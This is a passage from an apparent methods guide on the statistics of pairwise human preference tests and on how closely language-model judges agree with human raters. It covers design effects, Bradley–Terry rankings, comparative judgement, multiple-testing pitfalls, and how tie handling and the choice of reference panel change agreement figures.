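With five raters and a correlation of 0.4 between their votes, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6. The 300 votes therefore give as much information as 300/2.6, or about 115, independent votes, and the interval widens to between 51% and 68%.

Adding raters soon stops helping. Even a thousand raters on the same 60 pairs would be worth less than 60/0.4 = 150 independent votes, which is too few to detect a true 60% with 80% power. Adding new prompts helps more. The five readers could all judge 20 shared pairs and divide another 200 among themselves, 40 each. Everyone would still read 60 pairs, but the 300 votes would be worth about 196 independent ones, and the shared pairs would still show how well the raters agree.

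### New prompts and new readers

The design effect corrects for shared prompts but not for shared raters, so it treats the five readers as the whole audience, while the company wants to know about thousands of customers. Suppose the five readers chose the new version in 31, 33, 36, 39 and 41 of the 60 pairs. All five preferred it overall, but five readers are a small sample.

A sign test over raters uses only the direction of each person's overall preference. If readers in general were evenly divided, all five raters on a panel would lean the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. That is above the customary limit of 0.05, so five raters can't pass this test even if they are unanimous and judge a thousand pairs each. Six unanimous raters would pass, because the probability falls to 0.031.

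A *t* interval also uses the size of each reader's preference. The five win rates have a mean of 60% and a standard error of 3.1 points. With so few raters, the multiplier is 2.78 instead of 1.96, which gives an interval of 51% to 69%. This is stronger evidence than the sign test provides, but it assumes that readers' win rates are roughly normally distributed, which five values are too few to confirm. The interval also applies only to these 60 pairs.

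To generalise to new prompts and new readers, the evaluator can resample both prompts and raters. A computer draws 60 prompts from the 60 at random with replacement, so some repeat and others are left out. It draws five raters in the same way and calculates the win rate from those raters' votes on those prompts. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the win rates forms the interval. In the example, this interval is roughly 50% to 70%, so a lead that looked safe when the 300 votes were treated as independent is borderline.

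Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how much difference this makes. They used 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 people had rated for safety, and simulated a comparison between a model that matched the human ratings and one with some of its ratings changed at random. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value on one measure was 0.045 when they resampled whole raters and 0.019 when they ignored who had given each rating. In a second set, where the same people rated comments in batches of 20, accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result from 500 to 2,500 on four of eight measures.

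Resampling cannot make up for a panel that is too small or too uniform. Drawing five raters with replacement from a panel of five gives only 126 different combinations, and none includes a kind of reader who was not on the panel. An interval computed from five editors, for example, applies only to editors.

### Reliability on individual pairs

The overall win rate is enough for a decision about a release. An evaluator who wants to test a model judge against the panel also needs to know which story in each pair the panel preferred, and here extra raters on the same pair do help. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of their average vote:

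reliability of *k* raters = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* is the reliability of a single rater, measured by the correlation between two raters' votes on the same pairs. The result is the expected correlation between this panel's averages and those of another panel of the same size from the same pool of people.

| Correlation between two raters | One rater | Three raters | Five raters |
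|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

A panel needs six raters to reach a reliability of 0.8 if the average correlation between raters is 0.4, and 16 if it is 0.2. In the Human Creativity Benchmark, the average correlation for ad images in the ideation phase was about 0.2, so five professionals are too few to establish which individual image their profession prefers.

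The formula assumes that raters are interchangeable and that their errors are independent. A shared bias, such as a preference for confident writing, therefore raises the calculated reliability.

The best number of raters per item therefore depends on the purpose. In the simulations by Pandita and colleagues, it ranged from one to 100, depending on the data and the measure. On the safety conversations, measures that compare the whole spread of opinion, rather than just the most common answer, generally needed more ratings per conversation but fewer ratings in total.

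### Ranking more than two systems

With three or more systems, the evaluator needs a way to combine results from different pairings. The Bradley–Terry model gives each system a strength *s* and sets the probability that system *i* beats system *j* at

P(*i* beats *j*) = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)

Only the ratios between strengths matter, so the evaluator can fix one of them at 1. Many publications use θ, the logarithm of the strength, and write the same probability as 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

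Suppose the company also compares both versions with a rival's model, with 60 independent comparisons in each of the three pairings. The new version wins 88 comparisons in total, the old version 60 and the rival 32. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed results most probable. A computer can start with every strength at 1 and repeatedly replace each one with

total wins / sum over opponents of [comparisons with that opponent / (own strength + opponent's strength)]

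In the first round, the new version's strength becomes 88 / (60/2 + 60/2) = 1.47, the old version's becomes 1.00 and the rival's becomes 0.53. After more rounds, the strengths settle in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. Each system's predicted total of wins then equals its actual total, although predicted and actual wins can differ within a single pairing.

| Pairing | Observed wins | Wins predicted by the model |
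|---|---|---|
| New version against old | 36–24 | 40–20 |
| New version against rival | 52–8 | 48–12 |
| Old version against rival | 36–24 | 40–20 |

The model estimates that the new version would beat the old one 67% of the time, although the new version won only 60% of their direct comparisons. The extra seven points come from the results against the rival. Using these indirect results makes rankings more precise if the model's assumptions hold. Here a chi-square test of the predictions gives a p-value of about 0.04, which suggests that the assumptions may not hold. A company that only wants to choose between its own two versions should rely on the direct comparisons.

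The basic model's central assumption is that one number can represent each system's strength. That assumption fails if preferences are circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which also happens with model judges. The model also assumes independent votes, no advantage for outputs shown on either side of the screen, and the same strengths for every prompt and rater. The pork tasters violated the last assumption, as would a panel in which some readers want suspense and others want wit.

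The basic model doesn't account for ties either. Chatbot Arena has counted a tie as half a win for each side, while Diao and colleagues fitted the model only to decisive votes. Dropping ties shows which system people prefer when they have a preference, and including them shows how much the choice of system would matter overall.

Each additional system also leaves fewer votes per pairing, because *n* systems form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairings. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, Franca and Tong (2026) had nine raters compare short extracts from 12 experimental text generators and from real web pages. These 13 sources form 78 pairings, so the 300 usable votes averaged fewer than four per pairing and about 46 per source. Two generators finished above the real text, but the leader was only 73 points ahead of it, and on a rough calculation 46 votes leave a rating uncertain by about 100 points either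 way. Franca and Tong rightly read the ratings as broad tiers instead of an exact order.

They used Elo ratings, which were devised for chess and change after every comparison. In their version, a win over an equally rated opponent adds 16 points, and an upset adds more. The final ratings therefore depend partly on the order of the votes. A Bradley–Terry fit is better suited to a fixed set of votes because it uses them all at once, so their order doesn't affect the result.

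As a panel grows, its ranking of systems can stabilize before the score differences between them do. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a comparison of speech generators for Indian languages, the ranking closely matched the final one once there were about 200 raters for five systems, or about 100 for seven. Five systems probably needed more raters because the researchers required a rank correlation of at least 0.95, which is a stricter threshold for five systems than for seven. Swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation to 0.90 with five systems, but only to 0.96 with seven. In both cases, small differences in score remained uncertain.

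### Ten comparisons per essay

Education researchers have long used pairwise comparison to score essays and exam answers, a method they call comparative judgement. Their rules of thumb appear to require far fewer than 194 comparisons. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalysed the original votes from 101 judging sessions, most of them in education, and concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. Each comparison involves two items, so 40 essays would need 200 comparisons.

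An earlier analysis of 49 educational assessments, which Kinnear and colleagues set out to check, had recommended 10 to 14 comparisons per item for a reliability of 0.70 and 26 to 37 for 0.90. Both figures refer to scale separation reliability, which is the share of the variation in Bradley–Terry scores that is not due to estimation error:

scale separation reliability = (variance of scores − average squared standard error) / variance of scores

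If the scores have a variance of 2.0 and the average squared standard error is 0.4, the reliability is 0.8.

This measure can be misleadingly high when a study chooses pairs adaptively, using earlier votes to match items that seem close in quality. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce values above 0.8 from random data. This probably happens because an essay that wins its first comparisons by luck is then compared mostly with other early winners, so there are few chances to find that it is no better than the early losers.

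*On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) reports that disagreement between raters can also inflate the measure, because the model assumes everyone judges by the same scale. Based on simulations, the study recommends 41 comparisons per item.

A more direct check is to split the raters randomly into two groups, fit the model to each group's votes and correlate the two sets of scores. In one session with nine novice raters, Kinnear and colleagues found a scale separation reliability of 0.76 but a split-half correlation of only 0.26. Each half had only four or five raters, so the correlation understates the reliability of all nine, but correcting for this with the Spearman–Brown formula raises it only to 0.41. Kinnear and colleagues recommend aiming for a scale separation reliability of at least 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7. Reports on small panels should also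 give the split-half correlation.

More comparisons do not improve reliability much when raters' tastes differ. In three sessions where members of the public compared coffees, ice creams or pizzas, the scale separation reliability stayed below 0.8 despite more than 100 comparisons per item. Opposite preferences cancel out when pooled, which leaves the products close together on the common scale. Judgments of stories may also vary with taste, more like judgments of coffee than of exam answers.

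The guideline of ten comparisons per item works for essays because they vary widely in quality. Their scores typically have a standard deviation of 1.5 to 3.5 on the logarithmic scale. An essay 1.5 units above another beats it 82% of the time, whereas a system that wins 60% of the time is only 0.41 units above its rival. Ten comparisons per item can therefore rank essays usefully, but ten comparisons between two similar story models would give almost no information about which is better.

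### The best of ten versions

Suppose the company's engineers build ten new versions instead of one, all only as good as the old one, and test each against the old one on its own 60 pairs. Each version would win 30 on average, but the luckiest of the ten would win about 36. That is the same 60% win rate that looked promising for a single candidate, and here it arises by chance. There is also a better than one-in-five chance that at least one of the ten wins 38 or more and passes the significance test.

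This also happens when some of the versions really are better. The version with the highest win rate is probably good, but it was probably also lucky, so its win rate tends to overstate its quality. The remedy is to use the first round only to choose a candidate, then compare that candidate with the old version on new prompts and report only the second result. Reusing the first 60 prompts could repeat the error, because the winner may have suited them especially well. To detect a true win rate of 60%, the second round needs about 194 independent comparisons, though only for one version.

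Readers of a published ranking often can't see how many versions of a model the developer tested. Large developers could test several versions privately on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best score, according to work cited by Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. A company that reports a win rate should therefore also report how many versions it tested.

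### Checks on the result

Evaluators can use votes on repeated pairs, which should not count towards the total, to estimate how far careless votes have pulled the win rate towards 50%. If raters contradict themselves on 20% of repeats, and each vote has the same chance of being a slip, that chance is about 11%. An observed win rate of 60% would then correspond to about 63% without slips. Because such slips make a real difference look smaller and don't create one, they are a reason to collect more votes or write clearer instructions, not to distrust a clear lead.

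Leaving out one rater at a time shows whether the result depends on a single person. In the five-reader example, the new version's win rate is 58% without the reader who liked it most and 62% without the reader who liked it least. If the lead disappeared when one reader was left out, it would be evidence about that reader's taste.

Huang and colleagues applied a harsher test to rankings of language models by checking how few votes they could remove to change the leader. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the Bradley–Terry model. In one set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two was enough. Both were losses by one version of GPT-4 to much weaker models, and without them it moved from second place to first. In MT-Bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully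 written questions, they had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes to change the leader.

Huang and colleagues think the experts and the questions probably explain the difference. The gaps between models also matter, because two nearly tied systems can change places after any small change in the data. In professional basketball, removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team, and careless voting can't explain that result because the data are game scores. The test is best read as a warning that first and second place are practically tied.

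The test is easy to apply to a small panel. If the new version won 38 of 60 comparisons, one fewer win would bring 50% back inside the interval. The company should therefore treat 38 wins much like 37, rather than as proof that a threshold has been crossed.

If an evaluator stops a panel because the result looks good, no recalculation can repair the result afterwards. Suppose two versions are equally good and the evaluator checks after each fifth of the votes, stopping at the first significant difference. The chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%, because each check is another opportunity for a random difference to look significant. The simplest protection is to fix the number of comparisons in advance and analyse them once. An evaluator who wants to be able to stop early can plan the five checks beforehand and require a p-value below about 0.016 at each, which keeps the overall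 chance of a false alarm at 5%.

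## How closely do language-model judges agree with people?

A panel needs about 194 independent comparisons to detect a true win rate of 60%, and the company would have to repeat them for every new version of its story model. A model judge could take over that work, but the usefulness of its verdicts depends on how often they match people's. That agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with one another on the same outputs.

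### The first systematic test

Zheng and colleagues (2023) wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories such as writing, maths and roleplay. In one, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had no training as a chatbot. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged every pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and the researchers counted a tie whenever its two verdicts conflicted.

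On the first part of the questions, when both judges named a winner, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, compared with 81% for two people. With ties included, the rates fell to 66% and 63%.

The well-known figure of "over 80%" agreement leaves out ties, which removed 484 of the 1,343 comparisons between GPT-4 and people. Leaving out ties also inflates the agreement rate of a judge that often fails to name a winner, as the results for 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena show.

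| Judge | Agreement with people, ties excluded | Comparisons left after excluding ties | Agreement with people, ties included |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87% | 63% | 64% |
| Claude (2023) | 84% | 48% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 | 83% | 51% | 54% |

The three judges look almost equally good when ties are excluded, but GPT-4 is at least ten points ahead when ties are included, mainly because it named a winner more often than the other two. Excluding ties also removes the comparisons that people called ties, but this affects all three judges about equally.

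GPT-4 agreed with people more often than they agreed with one another, but this doesn't make it a better judge than a person. Suppose that in every pair 89.4% of people prefer the same answer. Two people then agree with probability 0.894² + 0.106² = 0.81, while a judge that always picks the popular answer agrees with a random person 89% of the time. If people are instead unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and two people still agree 81% of the time, that judge also agrees with a random person 81% of the time. The highest possible agreement on MT-Bench is thus between 81% and 89%, and GPT-4 was already in that range.

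Many of the pairs were also easy to judge. Agreement rose from about 70% for models of similar strength to nearly 100% for models of very different strength. A company comparing two versions of one model should expect agreement closer to 70%.

Some of the remaining disagreements were probably close calls. When a person's choice differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the person GPT-4's judgement. People found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. People can abandon a correct choice after reading a fluent explanation, so the 34% is weak evidence that GPT-4 had been right.

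### Agreement depends on the task

MT-Bench covers only chatbot answers. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, their collection of 20 existing datasets with human judgements. The models graded or labelled one item at a time, usually with the same instructions as the human raters. The researchers measured agreement with kappa for labels and a rank correlation for grades. Where several people had judged each item, they also calculated how well one person's answers matched the pooled answers of all the raters. This human benchmark is slightly inflated because the pool includes that person's own answers.

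The table shows results for GPT-4o, which had the highest average correlation and shared the highest average kappa.

| What the judge assessed | Measure | GPT-4o | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | Correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Factual consistency of summaries | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Plausibility of a reply in a telephone conversation | Correlation | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Translations from English into German | Correlation | 0.63 | 0.81 |
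| Replies in conversations about set topics | Correlation | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

Agreement among people explains only part of the variation. People agreed reasonably well about the replies on set topics, but GPT-4o still did poorly. On safety, its kappa was below zero, meaning it agreed with the raters less often than expected by chance. Bavaresco and colleagues attribute the poor safety results partly to models refusing to answer, and they replaced refusals with random answers. But random answers pull kappa towards zero, so a value well below zero probably means that the model applied a different standard from the raters.

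Every model had low agreement with people about how engaging a text is, which matters for anyone judging stories. All the models also agreed with people more about human-written text than about machine-written text, which is the kind an evaluator of generative models needs to judge. The two kinds of text came from different tasks, so this difference may not be due to whether a person or a machine wrote the text. Asking the models to reason step by step, or showing them examples, did not consistently improve agreement.

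These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better on many of the tasks. The variation between tasks is more likely to persist. An agreement rate measured on summaries gives little indication of how often the same judge will agree with people on dialogue.

### The judges of 2026

The largest recent comparison is *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), which ran 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgements. It used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, along with JudgeBench and RewardBench. JudgeBench has 350 pairs, many in maths and coding, with labels for which answer is objectively correct. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer.

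The table gives the kappa and rank of seven judges, including the best and the weakest on each benchmark.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1st) | 0.841 (2nd) | 0.898 (1st) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2nd) | 0.875 (1st) | 0.879 (4th) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5th) | 0.283 (20th) | 0.769 (17th) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17th) | 0.715 (5th) | 0.834 (10th) |
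| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 (18th) | 0.289 (19th) | 0.616 (21st) |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.392 (20th) | 0.271 (21st) | 0.679 (19th) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.376 (21st) | 0.372 (16th) | 0.798 (15th) |

Llama 3.3 ranks 15 places lower on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, and MiniMax M2.7 ranks 12 places higher. Part of this is noise, because 13 of the 21 judges have a kappa between 0.43 and 0.465 on MT-Bench. With 2,391 items, each kappa is uncertain by about 0.03 either way, so the difference between fifth and 17th place there means little. The differences on JudgeBench are far too large to be due to chance. Judges there have to work out which answer is correct, and the stronger models are much better at that. Norman and colleagues also switched off or restricted the reasoning of several models to make the comparison even, so those judges might do better in normal use.

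A high score on either kind of benchmark doesn't show that a model can judge stories well. Llama 3.3 ranked fifth on MT-Bench, but in the study by Tutone and colleagues it gave all 100 machine-written stories the top score for creativity.

Raw agreement on MT-Bench has barely changed since 2023. On pairs that people did not call ties, the 21 judges agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time, about the same as GPT-4 three years earlier. People also disagree with each other, which limits how high this figure can go, so a better judge can score only slightly higher. The answers in MT-Bench date from 2023, so even a perfect result would not show how well a judge compares the outputs of current models.

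### Is the agreement mostly luck?

Norman and colleagues draw a harsher conclusion from the same numbers. On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge, and they use this gap to measure how far raw agreement overstates a judge's ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had raw agreement of 0.849 and kappa of 0.511.

Correcting for chance cannot produce a gap that large. The researchers put the agreement expected by chance at about one-third, because there are three possible verdicts. That would give a kappa of

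(0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.77.

If there were only two possible verdicts and the agreement expected by chance were 50%, kappa would be 0.70. A kappa of 0.511 would require an expected agreement of 69%, which is impossible if people and judges choose the two sides about equally often.

The two figures almost certainly cover different items. The researchers define the raw rate to exclude every pair that people called a tie, but they calculate kappa from the human labels for the whole benchmark, which include ties. To see how much this matters, suppose people compare 100 pairs, call 20 a tie, and prefer one side in 40 and the other in 40. The judge never calls a tie, picks each side half the time, and agrees with people on 68 of the 80 decisive pairs.

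| | The 80 decisive pairs | All 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 68/80 = 0.85 | 68/100 = 0.68 |
| Expected agreement | 0.50 | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.40 |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The 0.85 in the first column is 38 points higher than the 0.47 in the second, almost exactly the average gap that Norman and colleagues report. The correction for chance accounts for only 15 of those points. The other 23 arise because the judge gets every tie wrong and the raw rate excludes ties.

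RewardBench supports this reading. Its pairs all have a winner, so raw agreement and kappa should be consistent. If chance agreement is 0.5, Gemini's raw agreement of 0.956 implies a kappa of 0.91, which is close to the reported 0.90.

The low kappas on MT-Bench thus reflect frequent disagreement over whether two answers are equally good, more than they reflect agreement by luck. When people do prefer one answer, the judges usually share that preference. The decisive pairs are therefore largely reliable for learning which of two systems people prefer, but the low kappa matters for judging when two outputs are interchangeable.

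People agree with each other no better on the same task, with a kappa near 0.5. In the 2023 data, two people agreed on 63% of the first-part comparisons and 67% of the second-part ones, with ties included. If one-third agreement is expected by chance, those rates correspond to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.51. Nine of the 21 judges reached at least 0.45, though the comparison is rough because the two studies did not use exactly the same votes.

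An evaluator who reports both raw agreement and kappa should calculate them on the same items, and state how many ties there were and whether the calculations included them.

### Expert advice and images

When a task needs specialist knowledge, language-model judges can agree with experts less often than the experts agree with one another. Szymanski and colleagues had GPT-4 choose between two other OpenAI models' answers to 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health. Dietitians compared the same pairs of answers about diet, and psychologists compared those about mental health. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time, while the dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time. For the psychologists, the figures were 60% and 72%. People without this training agreed with GPT-4 more often, 80% of the time.

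The experts' written reasons help explain the gap. Dietitians rejected answers that contained misleading claims about carbohydrates or made a risky diet sound harmless, and a psychologist objected to an answer that suggested a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often missed such problems and favoured the more detailed answer. When the researchers told it to act as an expert, its agreement with the experts rose by four points in both fields.

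That improvement is too small to rely on. Every overall agreement rate between GPT-4 and the experts is a multiple of 4%, which suggests that each is based on 25 verdicts, so a four-point difference would come from a single question. If so, the 95% interval around the 64% agreement on diet advice runs from 45% to 80%. The shortfall is plausible and appears in both fields, but its size is very uncertain.

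*Generation Navigator* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used a model judge to train a system that generates a picture, inspects it and decides whether to edit it or start again. The judge graded each picture separately, with 70% of the grade for following the instructions and 30% for visual quality. As a check on the judge, eight people each compared 40 pairs. They agreed with it on 70.3% of the pairs with a clear preference.

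With two options and a 50% chance of agreeing at random, 70.3% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.41. Whether that is good depends on how often two people agree about the same pictures, which the study doesn't report. The judge is nearly as good as another person if two people agree 72% of the time, but much worse if they agree 90% of the time. The researchers also chose pairs with small, medium and large differences in the judge's grades. A different mix would have changed the result, because judges and people agree more often when the difference is large.

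### Right about systems, wrong about single items

Language-model judges may rank systems almost exactly as people do even if they often disagree with people on single pairs of outputs. Diao and colleagues tested nine video-generation systems and found a rank correlation of 0.98 between the model judges' average scores and people's preferences, with only the last two systems in a different order. On single pairs of videos, the same average scores agreed with people 73.3% of the time.

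Averaging explains how both can be true. Suppose people prefer the new version's output in 60% of pairs, and a judge agrees with them on 73% of pairs whichever version they prefer. The judge picks the new version when it agrees with people who prefer the new one, and when it disagrees with people who prefer the old one:

0.60 × 0.73 + 0.40 × 0.27 = 0.546

The errors lower the better version's win rate from 60% to 54.6%, but it is still ahead, and its lead becomes clear with enough pairs.

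| Pairs judged | Chance that the judge puts the better version ahead if people prefer it in 60% of pairs | The same if people prefer it in 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 59% |
| 60 | 76% | 93% |
| 240 | 92% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | over 99% |

These chances assume that the pairs are independent. Detecting the smaller lead, a win rate of 54.6%, with 80% power takes about 920 comparisons, almost five times the 194 needed with human verdicts. Model verdicts are so cheap that the extra comparisons are often worthwhile, provided the company has enough different prompts.

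The calculation assumes the judge errs at the same rate in both directions. Suppose people compare 100 pairs and prefer the new version in 60 and the old one in 40. A second judge agrees with them on 73% of pairs, the same as the first judge, but people preferred the new version in 22 of its 27 disagreements and the old one in only five. This judge picks the new version 60 − 22 + 5 = 43 times, so it rates the old version better overall. With more pairs and the same error rates, this wrong result would appear more statistically certain.

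In the video results, the judges gave GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol practically the same average score, 3.736 and 3.735 out of 5. People's votes put them 200 Elo points apart, so people would choose GLM's video about 76% of the time. Diao and colleagues also found that people chose Sol's videos 16 percentage points less often than the judges did. The rank correlation is hardly affected by this disagreement because it counts only the order of the systems, not the distances between them.

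The judge that agrees most often with people on single items may not be the one that ranks systems best. In a comparison of three judging set-ups, the one with the highest agreement on single pairs had the lowest rank correlation.

| Judge | Rank correlation with people, nine systems | Agreement with people on single pairs | Pairs the judge tied although people had a preference |
|---|---|---|---|
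| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.98 | 70.5% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.80 | 73.3% | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with an audio model | 0.90 | 69.6% | 14% |
| Average of the three | 0.98 | 73.3% | 6% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash gave both outputs the same score in almost half of the pairs where people had a preference, and the agreement rate excludes those pairs. A judge that gives a verdict mainly on easier pairs can appear more accurate than it is, as with GPT-3.5 in 2023. Averaging the three judges' scores broke most of the ties without lowering agreement.

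The judges agreed with people less often when two videos had similar average scores. Agreement was 63% when the scores differed by less than 0.2, which happened in about a third of pairs, and 86% when they differed by at least 0.5. An evaluator could therefore accept the judges' verdicts when the scores are far apart and ask people to judge the close pairs.

A correlation of 0.98 is also easier to reach when systems differ widely. According to the ratings fitted to people's votes, the best of the nine systems would beat the worst about 96% of the time, and almost any sensible judge would rank those two correctly. The company's two versions are likely to be much closer, so a bias too small to change a ranking of nine systems could still reverse the result. Before relying on a judge to choose between them, the company should compare the win rates that the judge and people give the new version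 on the same pairs, and count the judge's errors separately for each version.

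## Which people should a judge agree with, and when can it replace one?

How often a model judge agrees with people depends on the people as well as the judge. An evaluator therefore has to choose a reference panel before testing a judge, and then decide how closely the judge must agree with that panel to replace a member.

### One judge and two panels

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), a dataset that many researchers use to test model judges, contains grades from three experts and five crowdworkers for the same 1,600 summaries, which 16 systems wrote of 100 news articles. Both panels graded coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance from 1 to 5. For an article about a guard who slipped on a manhole cover outside Buckingham Palace, one system wrote that "the entire incident was caught on a manhole cover". The experts gave this summary 2.0 for consistency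 and gave an accurate one 5.0. The crowdworkers gave the same two summaries 3.4 and 3.8.

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compares one judge's grades with each panel's average grades. The judge is Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from 2024. The table shows the correlations.

| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers | One crowdworker and the other four |
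|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The low correlations with the crowdworkers don't reflect a fault in the judge, because the experts' grades predicted the crowdworkers' grades no better. A stronger judge didn't help either. Across six versions of the model, the largest 64 times the size of the smallest, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers stayed between 0.02 and 0.05. The crowdworkers weren't grading at random, since the reliability of their average grade was about 0.83, within the experts' range of 0.71 to 0.96. An evaluator with only the crowdworkers' grades would have found the panel reliable and concluded that the judge was useless.

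Narayanan then calculated eta squared, the share of the variation in each panel's grades that lay between systems. Suppose one system's two summaries get 4 and 5, and another's get 2 and 3. The squared distances of the four grades from their mean of 3.5 add up to 5. Replacing each grade with its system's average, 4.5 or 2.5, gives a sum of 4, so the systems account for 4/5, or 80%, of the variation. With 16 systems and 1,600 summaries, grades unrelated to the systems would still give an eta squared of about 15/1,599, or 0.9%, by chance.

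In SummEval, differences between systems accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' grades, depending on the quality being graded, but only 0.6% to 1.2% of the variation in the crowdworkers' grades, which is no more than chance. The crowdworkers' grades do not separate the systems, so agreement with them cannot show whether a judge ranks systems well. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) found in the same data that individual experts agreed with each other much more than individual crowdworkers did when ranking the systems by relevance.

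It is less clear what the crowdworkers were responding to. Narayanan concludes that their grades varied mainly by article, but the articles account for only 11% to 16% of the variation, and chance alone would give 6%. The grades have a reliability of 0.83, so most of the remaining variation must come from reactions to individual summaries that the crowdworkers shared with one another but not with the experts or the judge. One possible explanation is a data error that attached their grades to the wrong summaries of the right articles. The crowdworkers would then still agree with one another, and their grades would still vary by article, but the grades would be unrelated to the systems and to the experts' grades. Narayanan checked the data by reproducing published values of Krippendorff's alpha, but this would not detect the mix-up because alpha would be unchanged. Fabbri and colleagues had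 already found almost no correlation between the panels, so any such error would date from the original dataset.

Narayanan's study is also limited to one family of models, one prompt template and one dataset, because none of the other 12 datasets examined allowed the same check on individual items. The panels also followed different procedures. The experts graded in two rounds and could see one another's first grades in the second, which raised their alpha from 0.41 to 0.71. In the first round they had agreed less than the crowdworkers, whose alpha was 0.49. The results therefore show that a claim of "agreement with humans" means little unless it specifies the panel, but not that experts are better raters. Narayanan also cites a case outside SummEval, a 2021 study of machine translation in which professional translators and crowdworkers ranked the systems quite differently.

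### Choosing the reference panel

The panel that tests the judge should be drawn from the people whose preferences the judge has to predict, such as readers for stories and dietitians for diet advice. In the study by Szymanski and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with lay people more often than with dietitians, so testing it against a cheaper lay panel would have overstated its agreement with dietitians.

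The company should also check that its readers can tell systems apart. A nearly even result between the old and new versions could mean the versions are equally good or that the readers chose carelessly. Adding 20 pairs comparing the old version with a much weaker model would help distinguish these explanations. If the readers don't clearly prefer the old version in those pairs, their verdicts on two similar versions are probably uninformative, and so is a judge's agreement with them.

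### When either verdict is reasonable

Even a well-chosen panel will judge some items that have no single correct verdict. A reader may think one story has the better plot and the other the better sentences, and accept either choice. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues call such tasks indeterminate in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025). They contrast a forced choice, where the rater picks one verdict, with a response set, where the rater marks every verdict that seems reasonable.

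Two pairs of stories can get the same split of votes in a forced choice even if the share of readers who would accept either verdict is very different. In the table, those readers are assumed to pick the left story half the time.

| Readers' opinion | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Only left is reasonable | 60% | 20% |
| Only right is reasonable | 40% | 0% |
| Either is reasonable | 0% | 80% |
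| Pick left in a forced choice | 60% | 60% |
| Accept right as reasonable | 40% | 80% |

An evaluator who treats the majority vote as correct would count "right" as an error in both pairs, even though 80% of readers would accept it in pair B.

Making readers choose when either verdict is reasonable can make the worse of two judges look better, because people and models may lean in different directions on those pairs. Suppose readers accept only one verdict in 60 of 100 pairs and either verdict in the other 40. When they have to choose in those 40, they pick the shorter story 32 times. Judge A gives the right verdict in 57 of the 60 clear pairs but always picks the longer story in the other 40, so it matches the readers in 57 + 8 = 65 pairs. Judge B is right in only 48 of the clear pairs but always picks the shorter story in the rest, so it matches them in 48 + 32 = 80. Judge B agrees with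 the readers more often, although it gave 12 unreasonable verdicts and judge A gave three.

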